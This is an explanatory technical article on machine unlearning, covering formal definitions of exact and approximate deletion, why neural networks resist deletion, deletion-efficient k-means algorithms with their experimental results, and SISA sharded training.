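# Deleting training data from machine-learning models: the trade-off between cheap deletion and accuracy

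## What it means to delete a training point, and why it is hard

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects particular examples in its training data. It is needed when people withdraw their records, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws let them do in certain circumstances, or when a developer finds that some of the data were wrong or planted by an attacker. Erasing a record from a database does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

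Developers can always remove that effect by retraining the model from scratch on the remaining data. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) note in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that a modern deep network may take several weeks to train and can cost millions of dollars, so few organisations could do this for every request. Nearly all cheaper methods reduce accuracy, use more memory, slow down predictions or leave less certainty that the data's influence is gone.

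### How a model comes to depend on its data

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its prediction for each input. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The loss measures how far the model's predictions on the training examples are from the right answers.

For neural networks the usual search method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random parameter values and then makes a long series of small corrections. At each step the computer draws a small batch of training points, works out the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

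new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient at the old parameters

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the length of the move. An epoch is one pass through all the training data, and training usually takes many epochs. The gradient in this formula depends on the old parameters, which depend on every earlier batch. This dependence causes most of the difficulty of deletion.

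### Exact and approximate deletion

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave the task a formal definition. Write A for the training algorithm, D for a dataset of n points, A(D) for the model that training produces, and D₋ᵢ for the same dataset without point i. A deletion operation R takes the data, the model and the index i, and returns a new model. It is exact if, for every dataset and every i,

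R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

"Model" here includes any metadata, meaning saved states, counts or partial results that the developer keeps with the parameters to reduce the computation that later deletions need. A deletion that leaves a trace of the point in this metadata therefore does not meet the definition.

The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data end in different parameters, so there is no single "correct" model for the deletion to reproduce. Suppose that training on D gives model P in 70% of runs and model Q in 30%, and that training without the point would give P in 40% and Q in 60%. If the developer left the model alone, it would always be one that retraining could have produced, but it would be P in 70% of cases instead of 40%, and that excess is the point's remaining influence. The developer can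 delete the point exactly by always keeping Q, and by keeping P with probability 4/7 and otherwise switching to Q. P then comes out in 40% of cases (0.7 × 4/7) and Q in 60%, as the definition requires.

The guarantee of exactness therefore applies to the deletion procedure, and nobody can check it by inspecting one finished model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), which uses essentially the same definition, notes that the same data can produce models with different parameters, and that different data can produce the same parameters.

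It also requires that the point to delete be chosen without reference to the trained model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong in models built around a few randomly chosen training points that serve as centres. If the published model reveals the centres, a requester can ask to delete only other points. Every centre is then certain to survive, whereas retraining would draw new ones. Ginart and colleagues call a deletion operation robust if it stays exact even when requesters know the model.

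Approximate deletion requires only that the updated model be close to a retrained one. The usual definition of "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of outcomes, the probability that the updated model is in the set may be at most e^ε times the probability for a retrained model, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.105. Mercuri and colleagues call a method that meets such a bound certified. Most deletion methods for deep networks have no proven bound, and their developers rely on experiments.

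The strength of a deletion requirement depends on which outcomes it compares. Ginart and colleagues compare whole models, while Mercuri and colleagues compare only the models' predictions for each input, which is a weaker requirement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any network one can build a second network that gives the same output on every input but still holds, in its hidden layer, everything the original extracted from its data. Comparing predictions alone therefore cannot distinguish the two networks.

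### Why deletion from a neural network is hard

Bourtoule and colleagues gave four reasons for the difficulty in 2019, and later work has changed the weight of some of them.

Their first reason was that it was not known how a single point affects the parameters. Techniques for tracing a prediction back to training data existed, but they needed second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and it was unclear how to adapt them to deep networks. This reason is weaker now. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate a model's output through the entire training run with respect to a weight on each training point. The resulting metagradient predicts almost exactly how that output would change if any given set of points were removed. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing one metagradient takes about as much computation as training itself,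 and the same metagradient can be used for every possible deletion. But each test question needs its own metagradient, and the method predicts how an answer would change without producing a new set of parameters.

Training also involves randomness in the starting values, the make-up of the batches, and even the timing of parallel computations. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the order of the data. Accuracy varied little (a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points around 90%), yet two such networks disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images. Training one network with a point and another without it will therefore produce differences of this size, whatever the point contributed.

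Each update also depends on all the updates before it. If a point shifts the parameters at step 50, the gradient at step 51 is computed at the shifted parameters, and so on to the end of training. Even a tiny shift can change the final network. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, the finished networks varied nearly as much as those with entirely different random starts. In one such pair, the accuracies after three epochs were 41.3% and 30.9%, although both runs finished near 90%.

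Those two runs also illustrate the last reason Bourtoule and colleagues give. Many parameter settings fit the same data about equally well, and a learning algorithm finds one of them. Nothing in the parameters indicates which solution training would have reached without a particular point.

When a deletion method uses only the data to be removed, its success can depend on the order of training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained language models further on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then tried to remove one dataset by gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the SGD update to raise the loss on that dataset. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average log-probability of the unwanted responses fell by 14.9 when that dataset had come first in training and by 2.9 when it had come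 last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the predictions of two models with different training orders move apart exponentially as the ascent continues, so at most one of them can end up close to the retrained model. The result applies to methods that use only gradients on the data to be removed, not to methods that also use the remaining data or prepare for deletion during training.

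Even without randomness, deletion can be hard because training discards information that deletion may need. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that keeps only the smallest positive example as its threshold. It returns 5 whether the positive examples are 5, 6 and 20 or 5, 19 and 20. After the example at 5 is deleted, the correct threshold is 6 in the first case and 19 in the second, but a developer who kept only the model and the deleted point cannot tell which. For datasets of n points from a domain of N possible values, ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits of information about the data, while supporting deletion requests of up to m points takes on the order of m·log(N/n) bits. The extra information has to be stored in the model, in metadata or as the retained data.

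### Replaying SGD from a saved state

Storage alone does not make it possible to delete a point with little computation. For example, training on 10,000 points in batches of 100 for 10 epochs takes 1,000 steps, or 100 per epoch. Each epoch uses every point once, in a random order.

The training steps before a point first appears do not depend on it. A developer who saved the parameters after every step of the first epoch can go back to the state just before that appearance, remove the point, move the later points up one place and continue training. The result is exact because a fresh shuffle of the remaining 9,999 points could equally well have produced the new order. But the first appearance is around step 50 on average, so the developer redoes about 950 of the 1,000 steps, or 95% of the training, and has stored up to 100 copies of the model to avoid repeating the other 5%.

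Longer training increases the share of the work that must be replayed, which reaches 99.5% with 100 epochs. Handling several deletion requests at once also increases it. The earliest of ten random points appears around step 9, which leaves 99% of the work to redo.

There are two ways to avoid full retraining. The first is to change training beforehand so that fewer steps depend on any given point, for example by training separate models on separate parts of the data. The second is to accept an approximate result. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) analyses a method that returns to an earlier state of the model, continues training without the point and adds random noise at the end. This always takes less computation than retraining, and the approximation has a proven (ε, δ) bound.

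### Models that make deletion easy

Some models have none of these difficulties. The simplest is an average. If five numbers have mean 6, their sum is 30, so deleting the number 10 gives (30 − 10)/4 = 5, the same mean as recalculating from the other four. The only metadata needed is the count.

Least-squares regression, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared errors, works the same way with larger sums. The best weights are w = G⁻¹b, where G sums the products of every pair of input features over all training points and b sums the products of features and target values. Deleting a point means subtracting its terms from G and b and solving again. For d features, standard matrix formulas update the weights in a number of operations proportional to d², regardless of the number of training points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 1,000 deletions in a row on six sets of features, and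 the weights stayed within 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a retrained model's. On 45,000 points, solving again from the updated sums was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining, and updating a stored inverse of G was 158 to 193 times faster.

The drawback is that the features have to be fixed before training. With image filters that Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed by hand, deletion is exact for every weight in the model, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 49%. With features from a large pretrained network, accuracy rises to 98%, but the guarantee does not cover the data used to train that network.

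Deletion is easier still with nearest-neighbour prediction. The model is the stored dataset, and it labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, so deleting a point means removing it from the dataset. The computer instead has to search the data each time it makes a prediction.

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) extend the method for deleting a point from an average to other learning algorithms. They rewrite a learning algorithm so that it depends on the training data only through a small number of sums, each adding up a simple function of the individual points. The system stores these sums. To delete a point, it subtracts that point's term from each sum and recomputes the model, which is then identical to one retrained without the point.

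Their main worked case is naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies simple probabilities estimated by counting. Suppose a spam filter is built from 1,000 emails, of which 400 are spam and 120 of those contain the word "prize". The estimated chance of seeing "prize" in a spam email is 120/400. Deleting one spam email with that word changes the estimate to 119/399 and the share of spam from 400/1,000 to 399/999. Cao and Yang applied this to a reimplementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, trained on real malware samples. Deletion took 987 milliseconds and retraining took one day and two hours, so deletion was about 95,000 times faster. They had to change 21 lines of code.

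This works because naive Bayes determines which sums to compute before it starts. Cao and Yang distinguish such algorithms from adaptive ones, in which each new sum depends on the results of earlier ones. SGD is adaptive, as is k-means clustering, which repeatedly regroups points around moving centres. For adaptive algorithms, they subtract the point's contribution from the latest sums and continue running the algorithm from its current state until it converges again. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 iterations on average, compared with 42 for retraining.

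They count this as complete deletion if some retraining run could have produced the same result. That is too lenient by the standard of Ginart and colleagues, which requires the distribution of outcomes to match that of fresh runs. It may not match, because a run that resumes from the old solution tends to stay near it, and the deleted point influenced that solution. Bourtoule and colleagues add that for adaptive algorithms the error of the approach grows without limit unless the number of queries is small, and deep networks need a great many.

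Ginart and colleagues grouped the properties that make deletion efficient into four design principles, none of which ordinary SGD on a neural network follows. Linearity means that the model depends on the data through sums, so a point's contribution can be subtracted, as in least squares and naive Bayes. Laziness means delaying computation until a prediction is needed, as nearest-neighbour methods do. Modularity means confining each point's influence to one part of the computation, so that only this part has to be redone. Quantization means rounding intermediate results to a coarse grid. Removing one point from a large dataset usually moves a result by less than the grid spacing, so the rounded value usually stays the same, and a quick check can confirm that nothing has to change.

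### The least that a stream of deletions can cost

Deletion requests arrive over time, and a method may need little computation for most of them and a lot for a few. Ginart and colleagues therefore define deletion efficiency as an average. The developer trains once on n points and then receives m deletion requests one after another. The average is the total computation, including the original training, divided by m.

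Training on n points takes at least on the order of n operations, because it must look at each point at least once. Each of the m deletions takes at least a constant amount of work, which adds on the order of m. The average per deletion, counting training, is therefore at least on the order of n/m + 1. Since m cannot exceed n, n/m is at least 1, and the lower bound is of order n/m.

With 10,000 points and 100 requests, this comes to about 100 operations per request, against roughly 10,000 for retraining each time. A method that needs as much computation to train as the baseline can therefore show an average speed-up of at most about 100 on this stream. The number of requests sets this limit, so it matters when comparing speed-ups from different experiments. For larger problems, Ginart and colleagues let the number of requests grow as a power of the dataset size, m = n^α, and call a method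 α-deletion efficient if its average computation per request stays within a constant factor of the minimum, n^(1−α). With a million points and α = 1/2, the minimum is about 1,000 operations for each of 1,000 requests.

The bound assumes that the computer works sequentially and processes the data during training. It does not apply to lazy methods such as nearest neighbours, because they do their computation at prediction time.

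### Deletion is not differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in a single point, the probability of any set of outputs changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. Because differential privacy restricts each point's influence from the start, it can look like deletion in advance.

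Differential privacy falls short of exact deletion because ε, its limit on each training point's influence, is never zero. Bourtoule and colleagues note that with ε = 0 the output would be independent of every training point, so the model could learn nothing. A developer aiming only for approximate deletion could train privately and ignore deletion requests, but Ginart and colleagues warn that the guarantee must then cover everyone who leaves. With ε = 0.1, one person's departure could change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 1.105, but fifty departures could change it by up to e⁵, or about 148. The developer would have to guess the number of requests before training and add enough noise for all of them.

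How well a deletion method works also depends on which data are deleted. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, show that adding noise to the trained model works well when the deleted data resemble the rest. When the deleted data are very different, such techniques fail, and deleting even one sample can take longer than retraining the model.

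Deletion also does not guarantee privacy. Retraining from scratch counts as perfect deletion for any algorithm, even one that publishes its entire dataset. Someone who sees the model both before and after a deletion may learn a good deal from the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on small least-squares models with an attack that tries to pick out the deleted points, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack did no better than chance with only the new model, but with both models it scored 0.953 for batches of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single deletion.

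Deleting one person's data can expose someone else's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. If five people hold the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the median is 5. Alice, who holds 9, then has her value deleted. If the median is taken as the lower of the two middle values, it is now 3, which is another person's private value. The paper also constructs a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy. With perfect retraining after each deletion request, however, an attacker who controls a few points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those points one at a time.

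## Two k-means clustering algorithms built for deletion

Ginart and colleagues developed two deletion methods for k-means clustering, a standard way to group similar points in unlabelled data. One rounds intermediate results and the other splits the data into parts. Each has one main setting that trades cluster quality against the computation a deletion takes.

### Ordinary k-means

The data are n points with d coordinates each, and the user chooses k, the number of clusters. The model consists of k centres, called centroids, and every point belongs to the nearest one. The loss is the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centroids. Finding the lowest possible loss is intractable in general, so the usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, improves a starting guess in rounds. Each round assigns every point to its nearest centroid and then moves each centroid to the average of its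 points. The starting guess comes from k-means++, which picks one data point at random as a centroid and then adds others one at a time, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid so far. Each round of Lloyd's algorithm compares n points with k centroids in d coordinates, so T rounds take on the order of n·k·T·d operations.

Each point contributes to one cluster's average in every round of k-means, so deleting a point moves that average slightly. Points near the border between two clusters may then switch clusters, which moves other averages in the next round. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) notes that refitting k-means without a single point can change the cluster of every other point. It proposes computing the centroids only from data that nobody will delete, but this does not help if everyone in the dataset may withdraw.

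### Rounding the centroids to a grid

Quantized k-means adds a rounding step to Lloyd's algorithm. In each round, it computes the cluster averages, shifts a grid with spacing g by a new random amount, and rounds each average to the nearest grid point. It then assigns the data points to these rounded centroids. It saves each round's averages, rounded centroids, shift and cluster sizes as metadata. Rounding can raise the loss, so the algorithm stops early if a round fails to lower it.

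To delete a point, the algorithm first checks whether the point is one of the k starting centroids. If it is, the algorithm retrains from scratch. Otherwise it goes through the saved rounds in order. In each round it removes the point from the average of the cluster that held it, then rounds the new average on the same shifted grid as before. If a rounded centroid changes in any round, the algorithm retrains from scratch. If none changes, training without the point would have led to the same model, given the same starting centroids and shifts, so the algorithm keeps the model and only corrects the saved averages and cluster sizes.

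The check takes on the order of k·T·d operations regardless of the number of points, and the metadata are also small. MNIST has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, or 47 million numbers. With 10 clusters and 10 rounds, the metadata for MNIST contain about 165,000 numbers.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 points and every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Removing one point moves each coordinate of the average by at most about 0.0001. With g = 0.01, the boundaries where rounding switches grid values are 0.01 apart, and the random shift makes every boundary position equally likely. For each coordinate, the chance that a boundary lies between the old and new averages is therefore at most about 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. If the removed point is only 0.1 from its centroid in that coordinate, the chance is about 0.1%.

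The risk of retraining adds up over coordinates and rounds. If that point is 0.1 away from its centroid in each of 10 coordinates, the chance of retraining over 10 rounds is up to 10%.

Without the random shift, an average could lie next to a boundary, where a tiny change can alter the rounded value. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) gives this reason for the shift and treats the method as one case of a broader class of stable algorithms.

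### A gap in the proof of exactness

When the algorithm retrains, it must choose the random shift carefully for the deletion to be exact. Suppose a deletion moves an average from 0.5000 to 0.5001, again with g = 0.01. Over all possible shifts, the old rounded value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4950 and 0.5050, and retraining without the point would give a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4951 and 0.5051. The check keeps the model if its value lies in both ranges, which happens 99% of the time. The other 1% of models have values between 0.4950 and 0.4951. For the deletion to be exact, retraining must give these models new values between 0.5050 and 0.5051.

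They do if the retraining uses the saved shift, because the next grid point is exactly 0.01 higher. In Ginart and colleagues' pseudocode, retraining draws a new shift instead. This spreads the 1% over the whole range, so values between 0.5050 and 0.5051 come out 0.01% of the time instead of 1%. Their proof doesn't account for this because it wrongly assumes that the shifts of the models that pass the check are still uniformly random.

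The resulting error is at most the chance of retraining, so it is small when retraining is rare. When a rounded centroid changes, reusing the saved starting centroids and shifts removes the error. This also saves some computation, because the rounds before the change stay the same.

### What the grid spacing controls

Ginart and colleagues prove that m deletions take on the order of m²·d^(5/2)/g operations on average, treating k and T as constants. The bound combines the chance of a retraining with its cost:

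- Removing m points moves an average by a distance of at most the order of m·√d/n. The factor √d appears because two points in a d-dimensional unit cube can be that far apart.
- The chance that such a move crosses a boundary in at least one of the d coordinates is at most 2d/g times the distance, which is on the order of m·d^(3/2)/(g·n).
- A retraining takes on the order of n·d operations. If any of the m requests forces a retraining, the proof cautiously assumes that all of them do, which gives m·n·d.

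The bound is the chance of retraining multiplied by the time retraining takes. n cancels out because retraining on a larger dataset takes longer but is needed less often. Doubling g halves the bound. Doubling d multiplies the bound by about 5.7, while the time for an ordinary retraining doubles.

The argument holds only if every cluster is reasonably large, because one deletion from a cluster of 50 points can move a coordinate of its average by 0.02. The algorithm therefore treats any cluster smaller than a fifth of the average size as if it had extra points at its previous centroid. This makes small clusters more stable but keeps their centroids from reaching the true averages.

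A coarser grid also raises the loss. If L* is the lowest possible loss and C = 8 ln k + 16, then

expected loss ≤ C·L* + g·√(n·d·C·L*) + n·d·g²/4.

The term C·L* is the known guarantee for k-means++, and the other two terms come from rounding, which moves each coordinate of a centroid by at most g/2. They stay small relative to C·L* only if g is much smaller than 1/√d. The bound shows how the rounding penalty grows with g and d, but it is a poor guide to the loss in practice. For k = 10, C is about 34, and real runs usually come far closer to the optimum.

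If g is fixed, the method achieves the minimum average computation per deletion, of order n/m, for up to about √n requests, or 1,000 for a million points. If g shrinks as 1/√n to preserve quality, the limit falls to about n^(1/4) requests, or 32 for a million points.

### Clustering the parts separately

Divide-and-conquer k-means assigns each point at random to one of w parts and runs ordinary k-means on each part, which produces w·k centroids. It then runs k-means on these centroids to get the final k. To delete a point, the algorithm reruns k-means on the part that held the point and then on the collected centroids. It can reuse the centroids from the other parts because they never depended on the point.

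*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Reddy, S K and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to records that are already spread over institutions such as hospitals. A deletion at one institution leaves the summaries at the others valid.

Increasing the number of parts, w, makes each part smaller (n/w points) but leaves more centroids to cluster at the end (w·k). Ginart and colleagues prove that m deletions take at most on the order of m·d·max(w, n/w) operations on average. If k is also counted, the two steps of a deletion take equal work when w = √(n/k). For Covtype, a dataset of 15,120 forest plots in 7 clusters, this gives about 46 parts, and they measured the shortest times at 32 to 64.

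The dimension d appears only once in this bound, as it does in the retraining time, so the speed-up over retraining does not shrink as d grows. There is no corresponding bound on the loss. In the experiments, the loss tended to rise with w, but for some datasets it varied more between random runs than with w.

Deletion is exact for randomly chosen requests because each point goes to its part independently of the others. The number of parts, w, must not reveal a deletion either. If w were calculated directly from n, removing one point could change w. Ginart and colleagues suggest rounding w to a power of two and retraining in the rare case that a deletion changes the rounded value.

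### The experiment

Ginart and colleagues trained each method once on each of six datasets and then had it process 1,000 random deletion requests one after another. They measured running time on a single processor core and divided the total, including the original training, by 1,000. The baseline was ordinary k-means, fully retrained after every request. All methods ran for at most 10 rounds, except that the baseline ran until it converged in the quality comparisons.

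They set g and w by simple rules based on n, k and d, because settings tuned on the data would depend on points that people may later delete. They set w to n^0.3, rounded to a power of two, which gives 16 parts for the two smallest datasets, 64 for the largest and 32 for the rest. In the table, the loss ratio is a method's loss divided by the baseline's.

| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Clusters | Loss ratio, quantized | Loss ratio, divide-and-conquer | Speed-up, quantized | Speed-up, divide-and-conquer |
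|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype (RNA from single mouse cells) | 12,009 | 10 | 4 | 1.158 | 1.439 | 163 | 15.6 |
| Covtype (forest plots) | 15,120 | 52 | 7 | 1.033 | 1.017 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 10 | 1.110 | 1.014 | 2.2 | 25.4 |
| Postures (hand positions) | 74,975 | 15 | 5 | 1.014 | 1.034 | 64.4 | 22.8 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 5 | 1.019 | 1.003 | 526 | 34.5 |
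| Botnet (network traffic) | 1,018,298 | 115 | 11 | 1.018 | 1.118 | 584 | 70.9 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of more than 100 times. That figure combines mean speed-ups of about 226 times for quantized k-means and 30 times for divide-and-conquer. The Gaussian and Botnet datasets account for more than four fifths of the quantized method's average. With 1,000 deletion requests, no speed-up in these tests could go much above 1,000 times.

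Operation counts explain the divide-and-conquer speed-ups fairly well. A deletion processes n/w points and w·k centroids instead of n points, which predicts speed-ups of 14 for Covtype, 27 for MNIST and 61 for Botnet. The measured speed-ups were 13, 25 and 71.

For quantized k-means, the speed-up depends on how often a deletion forces a retraining. Botnet has 115 dimensions, but its clusters hold more than 90,000 points on average, so one deletion hardly moves a centroid. On MNIST, a deletion request took 29 seconds on average, compared with 65 for a retraining. Since checking whether to retrain is fast, nearly half of the requests must have forced a retraining.

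MNIST also shows how high dimension limits the choice of g. To keep the loss low, g has to be well below 1/√d, which is 0.32 for Celltype but only 0.036 for MNIST. To avoid retraining, g has to increase with the number of coordinates, since a boundary could be crossed in any of them. The paper's rule sets g to 1/32 for Celltype and 1/8 for MNIST. The MNIST grid is too coarse for the loss bound to be useful, and the loss rose by 11%, but the grid is still too fine to prevent frequent retraining.

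### Is the quality comparable?

Ginart and colleagues describe their clusters as comparable in quality to those of ordinary k-means. Eight of the twelve comparisons support this claim, with a loss within 4% of the baseline's. Divide-and-conquer did 12% worse on Botnet, but the baseline's own loss varied by about as much between runs. The clearest exception is Celltype, where the loss rose by 16% with the grid and by 44% with divide-and-conquer. A 44% increase in squared distance means that points lie about 20% farther from their centroids. The match between the clusters and the true cell types, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 to 0.34 with the grid and to 0.29 with divide-and-conquer.

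Unequal cluster sizes are a likely cause of the 44%. The clusters in Celltype have 6,506, 2,328, 2,201 and 974 points (Pan, Sima and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters*), so each of 16 random parts has about 407 points from the largest cluster and 61 from the smallest. When divide-and-conquer combines the parts, it gives every centroid the same weight, regardless of how many points it represents. Pan and colleagues tested a method that weights each centroid by its number of points. With the data spread unevenly over 100 holders, its loss on Celltype was 1.03 times the baseline's, compared with 1.46 times for divide-and-conquer.

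Ginart and colleagues mention weighting as a possible extension. They also suggest that divide-and-conquer is probably better for severely unbalanced data, but it had the higher loss of the two algorithms on Celltype.

Whether the time saved is worth the loss in quality depends on how long retraining takes. A conference reviewer of the paper by Ginart and colleagues objected that k-means is already fast, so cutting minutes to seconds may not matter in practice. The objection is convincing for Celltype, where a full retraining took 4.2 seconds. For Botnet, it took ten minutes. Retraining after each of 1,000 deletions would therefore take about a week, compared with 17 minutes for quantized k-means and 2.4 hours for divide-and-conquer. But an organisation that can let deletion requests accumulate could delete all 1,000 points with one ten-minute retraining.

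Neither method removes a deleted record's influence on how the data was prepared. A statistical procedure reduced the Celltype dataset from 23,433 dimensions to 10, using records that people might later delete. The authors also scaled most of the datasets to the unit interval once, using the largest and smallest values, and they note that deleting one of those extreme points would require retraining.

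None of the datasets had more than 784 dimensions or 11 clusters. With many more clusters, the final step of divide-and-conquer would take up most of the computation. By the same count of operations, the predicted speed-up for a million points, 64 parts and 1,000 clusters is about 13.

### Requests that are not random

The 1,000 random requests removed less than 10% of each dataset and hardly changed the quality of the clusters. Real requests may follow a pattern. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, which prompts those people to ask for deletion. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports image classification experiments in which deleting data chosen for its value to the model did clearly more damage than deleting data at random.

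With quantized k-means, unusual records take the most computation to delete. The farther a point lies from its centroid, the more its removal moves the average. Distant points are also more likely to become starting centroids, and deleting a starting centroid forces a retraining. If people with unusual records withdraw more often than others, the speed-up will be lower than in the experiment. A requester who knew the starting centroids could force a retraining every time by asking to delete them.

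Such requesters cannot slow down divide-and-conquer, because the size of the largest part limits the computation any deletion needs. But they can make it inexact. Someone who knew the parts could empty one by deleting all its points, whereas retraining would spread the remaining points over all the parts. Ginart and colleagues consider quantized k-means exact even against requesters who know the model. But a requester who avoids deleting the starting centroids keeps them all in place, which is the problem Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe for randomly chosen centres.

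Pan and colleagues analyse deliberately chosen deletion requests for a simpler method, which stops after k-means++ and uses the starting centroids as the model. Each centroid is a data point, so deleting any other point leaves the model unchanged. If the deleted point is a centroid, the algorithm keeps the centroids picked before it and redraws the rest, which Pan and colleagues prove is exact for requests made without reference to the model. A random request deletes a centroid with probability k/n, or about once in 3,000 requests for Celltype. For deliberately chosen points, Pan and colleagues' bound on this probability is k times as large, and it grows further if cluster sizes are unequal or some points lie far from the rest.

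As part of a system for data spread over many holders, the method was on average 84 times faster than complete retraining on seven datasets with random deletion requests. Its disadvantage is that the centroids stay at their starting points instead of moving to the averages of their clusters.

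## Neural networks trained on separate shards of the data

Divide-and-conquer k-means speeds up deletion by letting each point affect only one part of the computation. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues posted a method that applies the same principle to neural networks, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. It is still the standard exact deletion method for neural networks. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey, sorts exact methods that avoid full retraining into two groups, SISA and non-SISA.

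### How SISA training works

The developer splits the N training points at random into S disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no gradients or parameters during training, so a point can influence only the model trained on its shard. To delete a point, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that model. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain on all the data.

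Slicing reduces the work further. The developer splits each shard at random into R slices and trains the shard's model in stages. The first stage uses only the first slice, and each later stage continues training with one more slice added to the earlier ones. The developer saves the parameters after every stage. If a deleted point lies in the seventh slice, the parameters saved after the sixth stage do not depend on it, so the developer returns to them and redoes the later stages without the point. The new saved parameters must overwrite the old ones, which still carry the point's influence.

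Points in early slices are used in more stages than points in late ones. To keep the total computation equal to e′ ordinary epochs, the developer spreads 2R/(R+1) × e′ epochs evenly over the stages. For 10 slices, that is about 1.8e′ epochs, most of which cover only part of the shard. Slicing also requires a learning algorithm that can continue from a saved state when new data arrive. SGD can do this, but a decision tree cannot, because new data may change the split at the top of the tree.

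To make a prediction, the developer runs the input through all S models and combines their answers. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Another is to average the probabilities the models give each class and pick the class with the highest average, which also takes into account the classes each model ranked lower. The rule should not depend on the training data, because deletions would then affect it too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weight the others, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify retraining it after deletions.

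Voting works only for classification. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies SISA to models that estimate the answers to count and sum queries on a table. Each model estimates the answer for its own shard, and the combined answer is the sum of these estimates.

As with divide-and-conquer k-means, deletion is exact if the developer assigns each point to its shard and slice independently of the other points. If the developer instead assigns points so that all shards are the same size, deletion is slightly inexact. After two deletions from one shard, that shard is two points smaller than the rest, whereas a fresh split would spread the reduction over two shards. Exactness also depends on the developer following the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider and suggest that authorities could audit the code.

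### How much retraining a batch of requests needs

If the developer handles requests one at a time, each needs N/S points of retraining, and SISA is S times faster than retraining from scratch after every request. A developer who has some time to respond can instead collect K requests and handle them together. Bourtoule and colleagues derive the expected cost as follows:

- A random request falls in a given shard with probability 1/S.
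- All K requests miss that shard with probability (1 − 1/S)^K.
- The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).
- Each shard holds N/S points, and the K deleted points drop out.

This gives

expected points to retrain = N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

With 20 shards and 8 requests, the expected fraction of shards that need no retraining is (1 − 1/20)^8, or 0.663, so the developer retrains on about 34% of the data. This is about 3 times faster than retraining from scratch once for the whole batch. Handling the requests one at a time would mean retraining on 8/20, or 40%, of the data. Batching therefore reduces SISA's work only a little, but it cuts the work of full retraining by a factor of eight. SISA's speed-up is 20 if the baseline retrains after every request and about 3 if it retrains once per batch.

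With K deletion requests and S shards, the share of the data used in retraining is roughly 1 − e^(−K/S). This is 63% when K = S and 95% when K = 3S, which is why Bourtoule and colleagues find that the gains from sharding vanish beyond about K = 3S.

They argue that this limit matters little in practice, because figures published by Google suggest that about one data point in a million is the subject of a deletion request. But whether it matters depends on the size of the dataset. At that rate, a billion points produce 1,000 requests, far too many for 20 shards if the developer handles them in one batch. A larger dataset also allows more shards, but even a thousand shards of a million points each would receive one request per shard on average, and the speed-up would be about 1.6.

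### Why slicing adds at most 1.5 times on average

Later stages train on more data, so they take more computation. With many slices, training through a fraction u of them takes u² of the total computation, so the first half takes only a quarter. When a point at position u is deleted, the work before it doesn't have to be repeated. The point is equally likely to be anywhere, so the share of work saved is, on average, the mean of u² between 0 and 1, which is one third. The developer redoes the other two thirds, so deletion is 1.5 times as fast as retraining on all the slices.

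For R slices, the exact average share is 2/3 + 1/(3R), or 70% with 10 slices and 67.3% with 50. Adding slices beyond about 20 barely reduces it. If the deleted point is in the last slice, the share is only 2/(R+1). Bourtoule and colleagues combine this best case with sharding to get a maximum speed-up of (R+1)S/2 for a single request, where S is the number of shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the maximum is 510, while the average is about 30.

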